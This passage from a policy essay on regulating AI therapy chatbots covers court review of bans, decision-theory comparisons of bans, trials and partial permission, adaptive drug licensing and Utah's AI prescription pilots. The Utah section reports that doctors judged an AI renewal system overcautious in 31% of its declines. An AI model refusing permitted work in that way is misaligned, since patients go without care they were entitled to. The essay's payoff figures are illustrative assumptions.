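The proportionality test gives a different result for the hypothetical chatbot. Its users are adults who can delete it, so there is no certain intrusion to weigh. Its benefit in the field is somewhere between about zero and 0.37, and whether a ban is proportionate depends on where in that range it falls. At zero, even a small risk of serious harm justifies a ban, but at 0.37 a ban could leave many people worse off.

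A permanent ban on the chatbot would also be hard to justify at the necessity step. A crisis protocol, a duty to report harms or a supervised trial would each burden the company and its users less, and a trial would produce the missing evidence as well. An EU court might uphold the ban anyway, because the risk to suicidal users is grave and judges defer to legislators on health, but that would mean only that the ban wasn't manifestly wrong.

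### Enforcement so far

The Act lets national authorities fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. Almost two years after the emotion recognition ban took effect, no authority appears to have announced a fine or an order under it. Employers may have stopped using the software, or authorities may not have looked. The lack of announced enforcement is therefore weak evidence either way, as is the lack of reported harm from chatbots. Budapest Bank remains the most useful precedent.

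### How US courts would review a ban on AI therapy

US courts have no general proportionality test. How strictly they would review a ban like Illinois's depends mostly on whether they see it as regulating a business or restricting speech. A business regulation needs only a rational basis, and legislators may rely on reasonable speculation without any data. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, and the state must prove the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. This test resembles the EU's necessity step, but the state bears the burden of proof and receives much less deference.

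The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) made the stricter review more likely. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, sued, and the state said it was regulating treatment. The court ruled 8–1 that her therapy is speech, whatever the state calls it. It held that the lower courts should have reviewed the law more strictly because it allowed some views and forbade others.

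Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling might make therapies that consist of speech "effectively unregulatable", as CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* reports. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026), the decision will probably make it harder for states to defend other rules on medical practice.

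*Chiles* doesn't settle whether courts will uphold AI therapy bans. Illinois forbids chatbots to act as therapists regardless of the views they express, so its law doesn't discriminate by viewpoint. The bans also rest largely on states' power to license therapists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), and the *Chiles* court noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

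The power to license talk therapy is now in dispute. Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy* (2026) describes the case of Elizabeth Brokamp, a therapist who wanted to treat clients online in New York and Washington, D.C., without a licence from either. She lost in New York and won in the D.C. trial court, and the D.C. case is on appeal. If states can't require a licence for talk therapy by humans, they will find it harder to defend an AI ban that relies on the same power.

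Nobody appears to have challenged an AI therapy ban in court yet. *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, identified *Chiles* as a possible route to a challenge even before the court had decided that case. AI companies have sued over other state bans. In July 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that digitally undress people. Mike Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, finds such apps repellent but criticises the law as far too broad.

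States have legally safer options than a ban. Courts are more lenient towards laws that only require companies to disclose uncontroversial facts, such as Utah's law on mental health chatbots, which AEI contrasts with the Illinois ban. Fraud has never had full free-speech protection, so a state can also act against a chatbot that lies about its credentials. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI under the state's medical licensing rules, alleging that a chatbot called "Emilie" had claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). Tech Brew's *A chatbot posed as a doctor* reports that the chatbot also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London.

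If a court applied strict scrutiny to the Illinois ban, it would examine the state's motives. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a press release from the state's licensing department (IDFPR), presents the act as protecting both patients and therapists' jobs. Protecting patients could count as a compelling interest, but protecting jobs almost certainly couldn't.

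The state would also need better evidence than it has. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. California relied on studies that mostly found correlations and small effects, such as children making louder noises just after playing. The court held that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof wasn't enough. Illinois would have case reports, tests with invented patients and a few pending lawsuits. An EU court reviewing a similar ban would probably accept that evidence, because under *Fedesa* courts resolve doubt in the legislator's favour.

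## Comparing a ban, a trial and permission in numbers

A court can rule out some of a state's options, but it usually leaves several for the state to choose from. For the invented chatbot, assume that three remain: a ban, a trial with a limited number of users, and ordinary sale. Kaivanto's model compared a ban with permission, and regulators had to estimate the value of further evidence separately. A simple table can compare all three options.

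### The payoffs

The figures below are assumptions chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow. Nobody has measured them, and readers can substitute their own.

Suppose 100,000 people a year would use the chatbot if the state permitted it, and their depression scores would improve by 0.17 on average, the earlier estimate for ordinary use. If one unit is a year of that improvement for 1,000 people, the benefit is 100 units a year. Suppose also that the chatbot either works, giving this benefit and injuring nobody, or is harmful, giving the same benefit but doubling its users' yearly risk of a serious injury from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The harmful chatbot would cause 100 extra injuries a year. The state has decided to count one injury as equal to a year's improvement for 2,500 people, or 2.5 units. The injuries therefore amount to 250 units of harm, and the net harm is 150 units a year.

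The figure of 2,500 is a value judgement that no trial could supply. If it were 1,000 instead, the injuries would exactly cancel the benefit.

The state plans for ten years and has these options:

- It can ban the chatbot, which yields 0, because nobody gains or loses anything compared with now.
- It can permit the chatbot, which yields 1,000 units if it works and −1,500 if it harms.
- It can let a tenth of the users have the chatbot for two years in a trial that costs 10 units. Assume for now that the trial settles the question and that the state then makes the right choice for the other eight years.

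If the chatbot works, the trial's users gain 20 units in two years, the trial costs 10, and all users gain 800 over the remaining eight years, for a total of 810. If it harms users, those in the trial lose 30 units, the trial costs 10, and the state then bans the chatbot, for a total of −40.

| Option | If it works | If it harms | Largest regret | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
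| Ban | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Permission | 1,000 | −1,500 | 1,500 | −250 |
| Trial, then the right choice | 810 | −40 | 190 | 385 |

### Worst case, regret and expected value

The worst-case rule that Gardiner defended under narrow conditions is called *maximin*. The worst results are 0 for the ban, −1,500 for permission and −40 for the trial, so a regulator who follows the rule bans the chatbot. The conditions probably have to be narrow because the rule favors a ban, which can't lose anything, over any trial that might. The regulator would choose the ban even if the trial's worst result were −1 and the chatbot almost certainly worked, and a state that always followed the rule would never pay for research on a product it could ban.

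*Regret* is how much less a choice yields than the best choice would have yielded, had the facts been known. If the chatbot works, permission is best, so a ban has a regret of 1,000 and the trial a regret of 190. If it does harm, the ban is best, so permission has a regret of 1,500 and the trial a regret of 40. The *minimax regret* rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the trial. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin. Unlike maximin, minimax regret counts the benefit missed through a wrong ban as a loss.

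The weakness of minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each case is. It would recommend the trial even if the chatbot had only a 1% chance of working, in which case the trial would lose about 32 units on average. It also doesn't always give a single answer. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that several policies can tie for the smallest maximum regret when the data can't show which treatment is better.

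To compare options by *expected value*, the regulator weights each result by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. At even odds, permission averages −250 (half of 1,000 minus half of 1,500) and the trial averages 385.

Nobody knows the real odds, but the state doesn't need to know them exactly. If *p* is the chance that the chatbot works, the trial beats the ban when

810*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 0,

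which is true when *p* is above about 5%. Permission beats the trial when

1,000*p* − 1,500(1 − *p*) > 810*p* − 40(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 88%. Between 5% and 88%, the trial is the best choice. A critic who gives the chatbot a 20% chance and a company that gives it an 80% chance should therefore both want the trial. If the only options were a ban and permission, the dividing line would be 60%, and they would disagree.

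### Permission for some of the users

A state can also let only part of the population use the chatbot. The idea comes from Manski's *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (2007), which argued that the US Food and Drug Administration should have options between full approval and none.

Suppose first that the state will learn nothing during the ten years. If it lets a share *s* of users have the chatbot, it misses 1,000(1 − *s*) units if the chatbot works and loses 1,500*s* if it harms. Raising the share reduces one regret and increases the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

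1,000(1 − *s*) = 1,500*s*, so *s* = 0.4.

Permitting the use for 40% of users gives a regret of 600 in both cases. In general, the share that makes the two regrets equal is the possible gain divided by the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss, here 100/(100 + 150). The share rises with the possible gain and falls with the possible loss.

Manski explains the appeal of splitting with an invented disease that has two possible treatments. Everyone who gets the wrong one dies, and nobody knows which is right. If everyone gets the same treatment, the whole population may die, but if half get each, half are certain to survive. A planner who uses expected value sees no gain in the split and gives everyone whichever treatment seems likelier to work. For the chatbot at even odds, partial permission yields −100 on average, so this planner would prefer the ban.

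Partial permission's regret of 600 is much lower than the ban's 1,000 but much higher than the trial's 190, because without learning the state never finds out that it was wrong. Manski's full proposal therefore changes the share as results arrive. In one of his examples, patients with a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years on the old drug. The new drug could give anything from zero to five years, so 30% of patients get it at first. As survival data come in, the range of possible results narrows, and the share goes to 28%, 35%, 50% and 98%. In the fifth year, when the new drug has proved better, everyone gets it.

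If the state did the same with the chatbot, 40% of users would have access for two years, and then either everyone or nobody would. This yields 870 if the chatbot works and −130 if it harms users, so the largest regret is 130, lower than for a trial on a tenth of users.

The obvious objection to partial permission is that it is unfair to treat people with the same illness differently. Manski replies that if the state draws lots, everyone has the same chance beforehand, and that the US has used lotteries for military service and immigration visas. But those lotteries share out a burden or something scarce, whereas copying a chatbot costs almost nothing. His comparison with medical ethics is a better defence. Medical ethics allows researchers to randomise patients when nobody knows which treatment is better, and partial permission applies in the same situation.

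A law or custom may still require the same rule for everyone. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) shows the drawback of this requirement. The regulator has to round the permitted share to all or nothing, so 40% becomes a ban and the largest regret rises from 600 to 1,000.

*Is it practical?* For US drugs, Manski suggests sales licences that cap the quantity and expire after a set time, while a long trial continues. He also mentions letting only some doctors prescribe the drug, or taxing it. Regulators already run limited-approval schemes, and an official can count chatbot accounts more easily than pills. But if the first 40,000 people to sign up get the accounts, they will be the keenest, and Manski acknowledges that capped sales produce less informative data than a lottery. The other 60,000 may use a general chatbot instead.

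A writer on the blog Healthcare Economist asks why anyone should limit a drug that helps, or sell one that may do harm. Those questions are fair once the facts are known, but partial permission is meant for the period before then. The writer also points out that longer trials would make drugs more expensive to develop, and that insurers might not pay until full approval. The cost objection is weaker for a chatbot, which is far cheaper to test.

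### What finding out is worth

The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after a study instead of before it. At even odds, the best immediate choice is a ban, worth 0. If the state could learn the truth today for free, it would permit the chatbot half the time and gain 1,000, so perfect information is worth 500. The trial is worth 385, which is 115 less, because of the benefits that most users go without for two years (90), harm to the trial's users (15) and the trial's cost (10).

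Information is worth the most, 600 units, when the chatbot has a 60% chance of working, because a ban and permission then look equally good. At a 99% chance, even perfect information is worth only 15 units, which is less than a two-year trial would lose through delay.

Health economists have a procedure for making this comparison. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, set out seven questions for bodies that decide which treatments a health service should pay for. The questions include whether the treatment is expected to be worth its cost, whether research is worthwhile and would still be possible after approval, and whether approval commits money that can't be recovered. Depending on the answers, the treatment is approved, rejected, given "approval with research" or allowed "only in research", where patients can get it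 only by joining a study.

The chatbot table can include the two research options, assuming that a study settles the question in two years and costs 10 units in every row, and that the group in the "only in research" study is too small to change the totals.

| Who can use the chatbot during the study | If it works | If it harms | Largest regret | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
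| Only the people in a small study | 790 | −10 | 210 | 390 |
| A tenth of users | 810 | −40 | 190 | 385 |
| 40% of users | 870 | −130 | 130 | 370 |
| Everyone, with withdrawal if it harms | 990 | −310 | 310 | 340 |

At even odds, the four options differ by at most 50 units, and each is worth at least 340 units more than an outright ban. The number of people who get early access matters much less than whether the state learns the result and acts on it.

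The last row is the least realistic. Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2011), in *Dangerous omissions*, point out that approval makes further evidence less likely. A company has less reason to pay for a study once it can sell its treatment, and doctors may think it unethical to give some patients a placebo instead of an approved treatment. They conclude that a regulator should sometimes withhold approval even from a treatment it expects to be beneficial.

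Spending that can't be recovered is another reason to hold off. Suppose the chatbot has an 80% chance of working. Selling it to everyone while a study runs then yields 730 on average, and a trial on a tenth of users yields 640. Suppose also that clinics must first spend 500 units on training and new systems. With immediate sale they always spend it, but with the trial they spend it only if the chatbot works, so the trial is slightly better, by 240 to 230.

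#### Waiting for somebody else's result

Economists call the gain from keeping a decision open *option value*. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced the idea for projects that permanently destroy a natural area. Suppose the chatbot has a 70% chance of working, and a neighbouring state has started a trial that will settle the question in two years. Ten years of permission would yield 250 on average and a permanent ban 0, so an official comparing only those two options would permit the chatbot. Banning it for two years and then acting on the neighbour's result would yield 560 on average.

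Waiting is better only if permission is hard to undo. If the state could withdraw the chatbot on the day the result came out, permitting it immediately would yield 610, more than waiting would. Companies and users resist withdrawals, so a state should assess how easily it could withdraw the chatbot before permitting it on that assumption.

The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn as the conditions for option value. It adds that waiting can also do irreversible damage, as with global warming. For the chatbot, that damage would be two more years of untreated depression.

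Waiting is also useless if nobody learns anything in the meantime. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes information that arrives independently of a project from information that only the project can produce. When only the project can produce it, the need for information is a reason to do some of the project rather than delay it. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental questions involved the first kind of information, because biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. Nobody can learn whether a chatbot helps people at home unless some people use it at home, so option value supports a ban only if a trial is running somewhere.

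### When the ranking changes

The trial looks good partly because of generous assumptions: its result is always correct, any harm is limited to its own users, and the product stays the same for ten years. The table shows how far the trial's range shrinks or moves when one assumption changes at a time.

| What changes | The trial has the highest expected value when the chance that the chatbot works is |
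|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% to 88% |
| The trial rejects 20% of good chatbots and passes 2.5% of harmful ones | 10% to 80% |
| The trial passes 55% of harmful chatbots | 46% to 81% |
| A harmful chatbot does ten times as much net damage | 28% to 99% |
| The product lasts three years | 27% to 68% |
| The product lasts two years | never |
| Harm from the trial spreads to everyone | never |

*A trial that can err.* The error rates in the second row are the conventional ones for a well-planned medical trial. Manski objects that the convention ignores the loss each error causes, whereas regret is the chance of an error multiplied by that loss. After the trial, a wrong permission causes a loss of 1,200 units and a wrong ban a loss of 800. The first is one and a half times as bad, but the convention tolerates wrong bans at eight times the rate of wrong permissions. A state that set the error rates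 according to these losses would permit harmful chatbots somewhat more often in order to ban good ones less often.

The third row is closer to what would happen. A tenth of the users is 10,000 people, plenty to detect a benefit of 0.17. But the harmful chatbot differs from the good one only in its rare injuries, and a trial that compared 10,000 users with 10,000 other people would detect a doubling of the injury rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 a little under half the time. The trial's expected value at even odds then falls from 385 to about 53. A trial with a quarter of the users, and as many people for comparison, would detect the injuries about 82% of the time and would be worth about 270, despite exposing more people to them. So a small, cautious trial can be the riskier policy, because it may miss the injuries and leave a harmful product permitted for the next eight years.

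At even odds, the trial has to give the right answer at least 62% of the time to beat a ban. Under minimax regret, even a trial decided by a coin toss would beat the ban. Its largest regret would be 640, compared with 1,000 for the ban, because a coin toss is never certain to be wrong. That is a good reason not to rely on minimax regret alone.

A person's permanent injury need not change the ranking, because the state accounts for its permanence in the price it puts on the injury. Even if a harmful chatbot did ten times as much net damage, the trial would still rank first at even odds, because it exposes few people for a short time. By minimax regret, the ban would rank first only if the damage were about 33 times as great.

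The ranking reverses if the harm spreads. Suppose that releasing the product to a tenth of users is enough to cause the whole ten-year loss of 1,500, as might happen with something that copies itself. A trial would then do as much harm as permission if the product is harmful, and less good if it is beneficial, so it would never be the best choice. At even odds, the state should ban the product. As far as anyone knows, a therapy chatbot does not spread harm this way.

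*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies machines that can make irreparable mistakes, such as surgical robots. Plaut recommends acting in familiar situations and doing nothing when the evidence is insufficient. A state could apply this in a trial by admitting adults with mild or moderate depression and excluding people in crisis, because the company's small trial produced almost no evidence about them.

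In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose scale can only increase. People learn about its dangers by using it more or by waiting, and the company may know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best possible worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the technology can grow and revising the cap as evidence comes in. A company that grows more slowly than the cap allows expects to learn something that might make it stop, and this slower growth can only help the public. The proof assumes that the company also loses when the public is harmed, even if it loses less. A chatbot company that earns the same subscription fee whether or not a user is harmed would have no such reason to slow down, and the regulator would have to rely on its own evidence.

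If a new version replaces the chatbot after three years, the trial's result can be used for only one year. At even odds, the trial still beats a ban by 35 units. If the product lasts only two years, the result arrives too late to use, and the choice is again between a ban and permission. Claxton and colleagues make the same point about drugs, where a price cut or a rival treatment can make a trial's result nearly worthless by the time it arrives.

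This objection is strong for AI, because companies update models every few months. But an update doesn't always make a result useless. Suppose the state goes back to a ban if the trial's result doesn't apply to the version on sale afterwards. At even odds, the two-year trial in the original table is then worth running if there is at least a 4% chance that the result still applies. The state can raise that chance by making the company keep the tested version available, or by running a shorter trial.

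The ban's regret of 1,000 assumes that the state never discovers its mistake. Manski observes that this usually happens with rejected drugs, since nobody takes them and no more data come in, whereas doctors' reports sometimes expose a wrong approval. The Illinois act comes close to preventing a trial, because it has no research exemption. A ban that allows research is the "only in research" option, which at even odds has a slightly higher expected value than a trial on a tenth of users. The calculations therefore support a ban on sale much more readily than a ban on research.

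They also change if nobody will pay for a trial. The state must then choose between a ban and permission, and the ban is the better choice whenever the chance that the chatbot works is below 60%.

### Harms to rights

Some critics reject numerical comparison altogether because they think nobody can convert a school camera's intrusion on pupils into units and subtract it from exam results. They argue that any figure would be invented, and that an official who wanted the cameras could choose a low one.

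A regulator can reply with a break-even analysis. Suppose the payoffs for the camera are the same as for the chatbot, apart from the intrusion, and let *R* be the harm of filming every pupil for a year. If the cameras are as likely to work as not, a trial followed by the right choice involves the equivalent of 4.2 full years of filming on average, so it is worth 385 − 4.2*R*. A state that bans the cameras without a trial is therefore acting as if *R* were at least 92 units, nearly as much as the yearly benefit of cameras that work, and it may well believe that the harm is that large.

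By the same method, a state that bans the chatbot at even odds and refuses a trial gives up 385 units, or a year's improvement for 385,000 people. Given these payoffs, that is roughly the benefit lost if legislators follow the principle that a machine should never act as a therapist.

This reply fits Manski's division of labour, in which society decides what counts as a benefit and how much it counts, and researchers work out what could be true. On his account, a researcher who assigns a value to privacy is making a decision that belongs to society.

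The reply doesn't answer people who think a right limits what the state may do, whatever the benefit. They would rule out the camera before anyone filled in the table. Their position is consistent, but it is incompatible with the EU's exception for safety.

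## Granting permission in stages

A trial ranked first in most of those calculations because of the assumption that the state would learn the truth within two years and act on it. *Staged permission* is a procedure for doing both. The regulator lets a limited group use the product early, tells the developer what evidence to collect, and widens or ends the permission when the results arrive. Regulators have handled some medicines this way for more than thirty years, and they have found it much easier to grant early permission than to get the evidence or act on it.

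### Adaptive licensing of medicines

A drug agency ordinarily makes one decision, to license a drug or not. In *Adaptive licensing* (2012), the European drug regulator Hans-Georg Eichler and colleagues objected that this turns an experimental treatment into a fully vetted one overnight, at least on paper. They proposed deciding in steps:

1. The agency licenses the drug for a small group, typically patients with few other options, on the strength of smaller studies than usual.
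2. The company and the agency agree in advance what further evidence the company will collect.
3. At planned points, the agency reviews the evidence and widens or narrows the licence.

In *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, Eichler, Baird and colleagues (2015) expected that licensing a drug in stages would lead to less harm, despite starting with fewer data, because fewer patients would take the drug early and they would be monitored. That holds only if the drug is used only in the group it is licensed for. Doctors can normally prescribe a licensed drug for other conditions without recording what happens, so an adaptive scheme has to restrict such prescribing.

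Calls for early access began in the 1980s with HIV patients, who could die before a trial ended. Eichler and colleagues argue that slow diseases are just as urgent, because each year without a treatment, one year's worth of patients reaches the point where it would come too late, whether the disease takes two years or twenty. This is only partly true of depression, because most people who miss a treatment this year could still benefit from it next year. The delay leaves them ill for another year, though it does a few people much greater harm.

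Eichler and colleagues would accept less certainty about a drug's effects when people get it early, but its expected benefits must still exceed its expected harms for those people. The invented chatbot would fail that test at even odds, although a trial was still worth running because of what the state would learn. So the chatbot should start in a research study, whose participants know that nobody is sure it helps, because a limited licence would imply that it does.

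### Europe, the United States and Germany

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) tried the idea in a pilot called "adaptive pathways" from 2014 to 2016. Companies submitted 62 proposals, and the agency discussed 18 of them in depth. Six went on to formal advice given jointly by the agency and the bodies that judge whether a treatment is worth paying for. Because the pilot tested discussions about plans, it couldn't show whether drugs licensed early worked, or whether the agency would have withdrawn those that didn't.

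Critics doubted that it would. Courtney Davis and colleagues argued in the *BMJ* in 2016 that companies often fail to deliver studies promised after approval and that regulators rarely punish them. Eichler's co-authors, who included staff of regulators, insurers, patient groups and several drug companies, had acknowledged a similar worry among the bodies that assess treatments.

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease on the basis of a *surrogate outcome*, a quick measure that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this might be the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company then has to run a *confirmatory study* to show that patients live longer or better.

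Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, 20 of them (43%) had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved. The FDA therefore converted at least nine without evidence that patients lived longer or better, mostly because it also accepts other measures, such as the time before a tumour grows.

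A 43% success rate doesn't count against early permission, because a trial was the better choice in the earlier calculations at any chance of success between 5% and 88%. The delays are a bigger problem. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished confirmatory studies, 35 of which had a study past its planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion over four years on 18 of the drugs with overdue studies.

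A failed study doesn't end a permission quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, but the company contested its withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress reformed the scheme in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory study under way before approval, companies must report progress every six months, and the agency can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. The first change probably matters most, because a placebo trial is harder to run after approval.

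Germany's scheme for health apps is closer to what a therapy chatbot would need, and its list includes apps for depression. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe listed apps, and public health insurers pay for them. A company that can't yet prove a benefit can get a provisional listing for a year, which the authority can extend by up to another year while the company finishes a comparative study. If the app still has no adequate result by then, the authority removes it from the list.

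The insurers' national association counted 68 apps listed between 2020 and the end of 2024. Fewer than one in five had proved a benefit when they joined the list. Many of the others did so later, and the authority removed several, including one for migraine. The German deadline works better than the American one because a German company has to act to keep its app on the list, whereas in the US the FDA had to act to remove Makena. The weakness of the German system is that a company sets its own price in the first year, so insurers can pay the most for an app when least is known about it.

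### What a slow withdrawal costs

The earlier table of research options assumed that the state would withdraw a harmful chatbot as soon as the study ended. Suppose the withdrawal takes four more years, about as long as Makena's, and the people who already have the chatbot keep it in the meantime. At even odds, the expected values become:

| Who can use the chatbot during the study | Immediate withdrawal | Withdrawal after four more years |
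|---|---|---|
| Only the people in a small study | 390 | 390 |
| A tenth of users | 385 | 355 |
| 40% of users | 370 | 250 |
| Everyone | 340 | 40 |

The size of the first group hardly mattered before, but now it matters a great deal. If the delay lasted more than four and a half years, selling the chatbot to everyone while a study ran would be worse than banning it. A regulator that has never managed to take a popular product off the market should keep the first group small, even if it is confident about the study.

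### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone furthest in permitting AI in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree with a company and the relevant licensing agency to relax particular state rules for one product during a limited, supervised period. According to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, one of the office's first agreements was for ElizaChat, a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers.

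The best-documented pilot is for prescription renewals by Doctronic, a health technology company. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, based on photographs. The AI can prescribe only preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and the app is for adults and doesn't cover severe acne.

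Both pilots loosen supervision in the same order. The Doctronic figures come from Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Nolla figures come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

| Supervision | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
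|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | About the next 500 patients |
| A doctor checks a sample | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |
| Length | 12 months | Until 5 October 2027 |

Some accounts of the Nolla pilot end the middle stage at the 500th patient instead of the 600th, but this makes little difference to what can be learned.

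Doctronic has published results for its first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two approved the renewal. When the AI declined to renew, doctors thought it was overcautious 31% of the time.

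The 97% is too high because a second doctor could overturn an objection, but apparently nobody rechecked the approvals, so a second opinion could only raise the score. If some doctors object more readily than others, a fairer test would also send a random sample of the approvals to a second doctor. The underlying result may still be good, since reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, according to State of Utah slides for the medical board. All the reviewers worked for the company, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

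These figures measure agreement with doctors, not whether patients took their medicine more regularly or stayed healthier, the benefit Doctronic promised. About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no "robust evidence on benefits", because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. After seven months the pilot was still in its first stage. Unless the state extends the agreement, the year could easily end before anybody measures a benefit. The published design also has no comparison group, so an improvement in patients' health could have other causes.

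Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. That was a good answer for the first stage, but it did not address the later stages, which the board feared. The two sides have since formed a working group, and the state says it included board members in preparing the Nolla pilot.

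A state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may count as a medical device needing the FDA's permission. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewals pilot, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That could change, so a pilot that is legal only if the FDA holds back is a weak basis for a permanent rule.

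### Whether the stages can detect a rare harm

The stages can detect common mistakes but not rare ones. Prescriptions that a doctor approved beforehand give the state almost no evidence about unsupervised harm, because the doctor would have stopped the worst errors. The evidence has to come from the middle stage. If none of Doctronic's 1,000 patients in that stage were seriously injured, the state could rule out only injury rates above about 1 in 330, by the rule of three. For Nolla's 500 patients, the limit would be about 1 in 170. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, Doctronic's middle stage would still have a 37% chance of no serious injuries, and Nolla's a 61% chance.

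The middle stage may also be weaker than the agreement suggests. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases at that stage rather than all of them. If it checked 100 of 1,000 decisions and found no errors, that would rule out only error rates above 3%.

Checking only a sample of renewals once the numbers grow is an even weaker safeguard. Suppose the AI makes one dangerous renewal in every 1,000, or ten in 10,000. A 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, doctors would have to check about 3,000 decisions, which would take 30,000 renewals with a 10% sample and 60,000 with a 5% sample.

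A doctor reviewing the sample can also miss errors in it, because the doctor sees only what the AI wrote down. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, much of the trouble began when people left out a symptom. If a patient on a blood thinner doesn't mention a recent fall, the record looks fine to both the AI and the doctor who reads it afterwards. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners such as apixaban and rivaroxaban. The company has to report any bad outcome it learns of, but a hospital that treats a bleed has no particular reason to tell the company. The state could find such cases by linking patients to hospital records, and could compare these patients with similar ones who renewed their prescriptions in the usual way.

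Utah mostly manages rare harm by choosing uses where serious harm is unlikely. A doctor has already prescribed every drug that Doctronic renews, and an unsuitable acne cream usually causes sore skin. This approach is sensible, but good results then support only uses with similarly low risk. Doctronic hopes to add diabetes injections later. Nolla is considering birth control, and its chief medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13. Each extension adds risks that earlier patients did not face, so it should start again at the first stage.

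### Sandboxes in the UK and the EU

A *regulatory sandbox* is a scheme in which companies try a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened an early one in 2016, and by 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had set one up for financial technology. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the British sandbox than comparable firms outside it. This shows that investors like sandboxes, but not that customers were safer or better off, and much of the effect may come from the regulator's apparent approval.

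The UK's medicines regulator began a sandbox for medical AI, called AI Airlock, in 2024. It used a handful of products to find out where the existing rules fit AI badly. The EU's AI Act also requires member states to set up sandboxes, and originally gave them until August 2026. Spain started early, with twelve high-risk systems. The main results so far have been guidance for companies on how to comply. That guidance is useful, but a regulator would learn little from it about whether a therapy chatbot helps people.

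The EU's sandboxes also differ legally from Utah's. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but the Act still applies, so no employer could use a sandbox to try out cameras that score workers' moods.

### Why let a company experiment freely up to a hard limit

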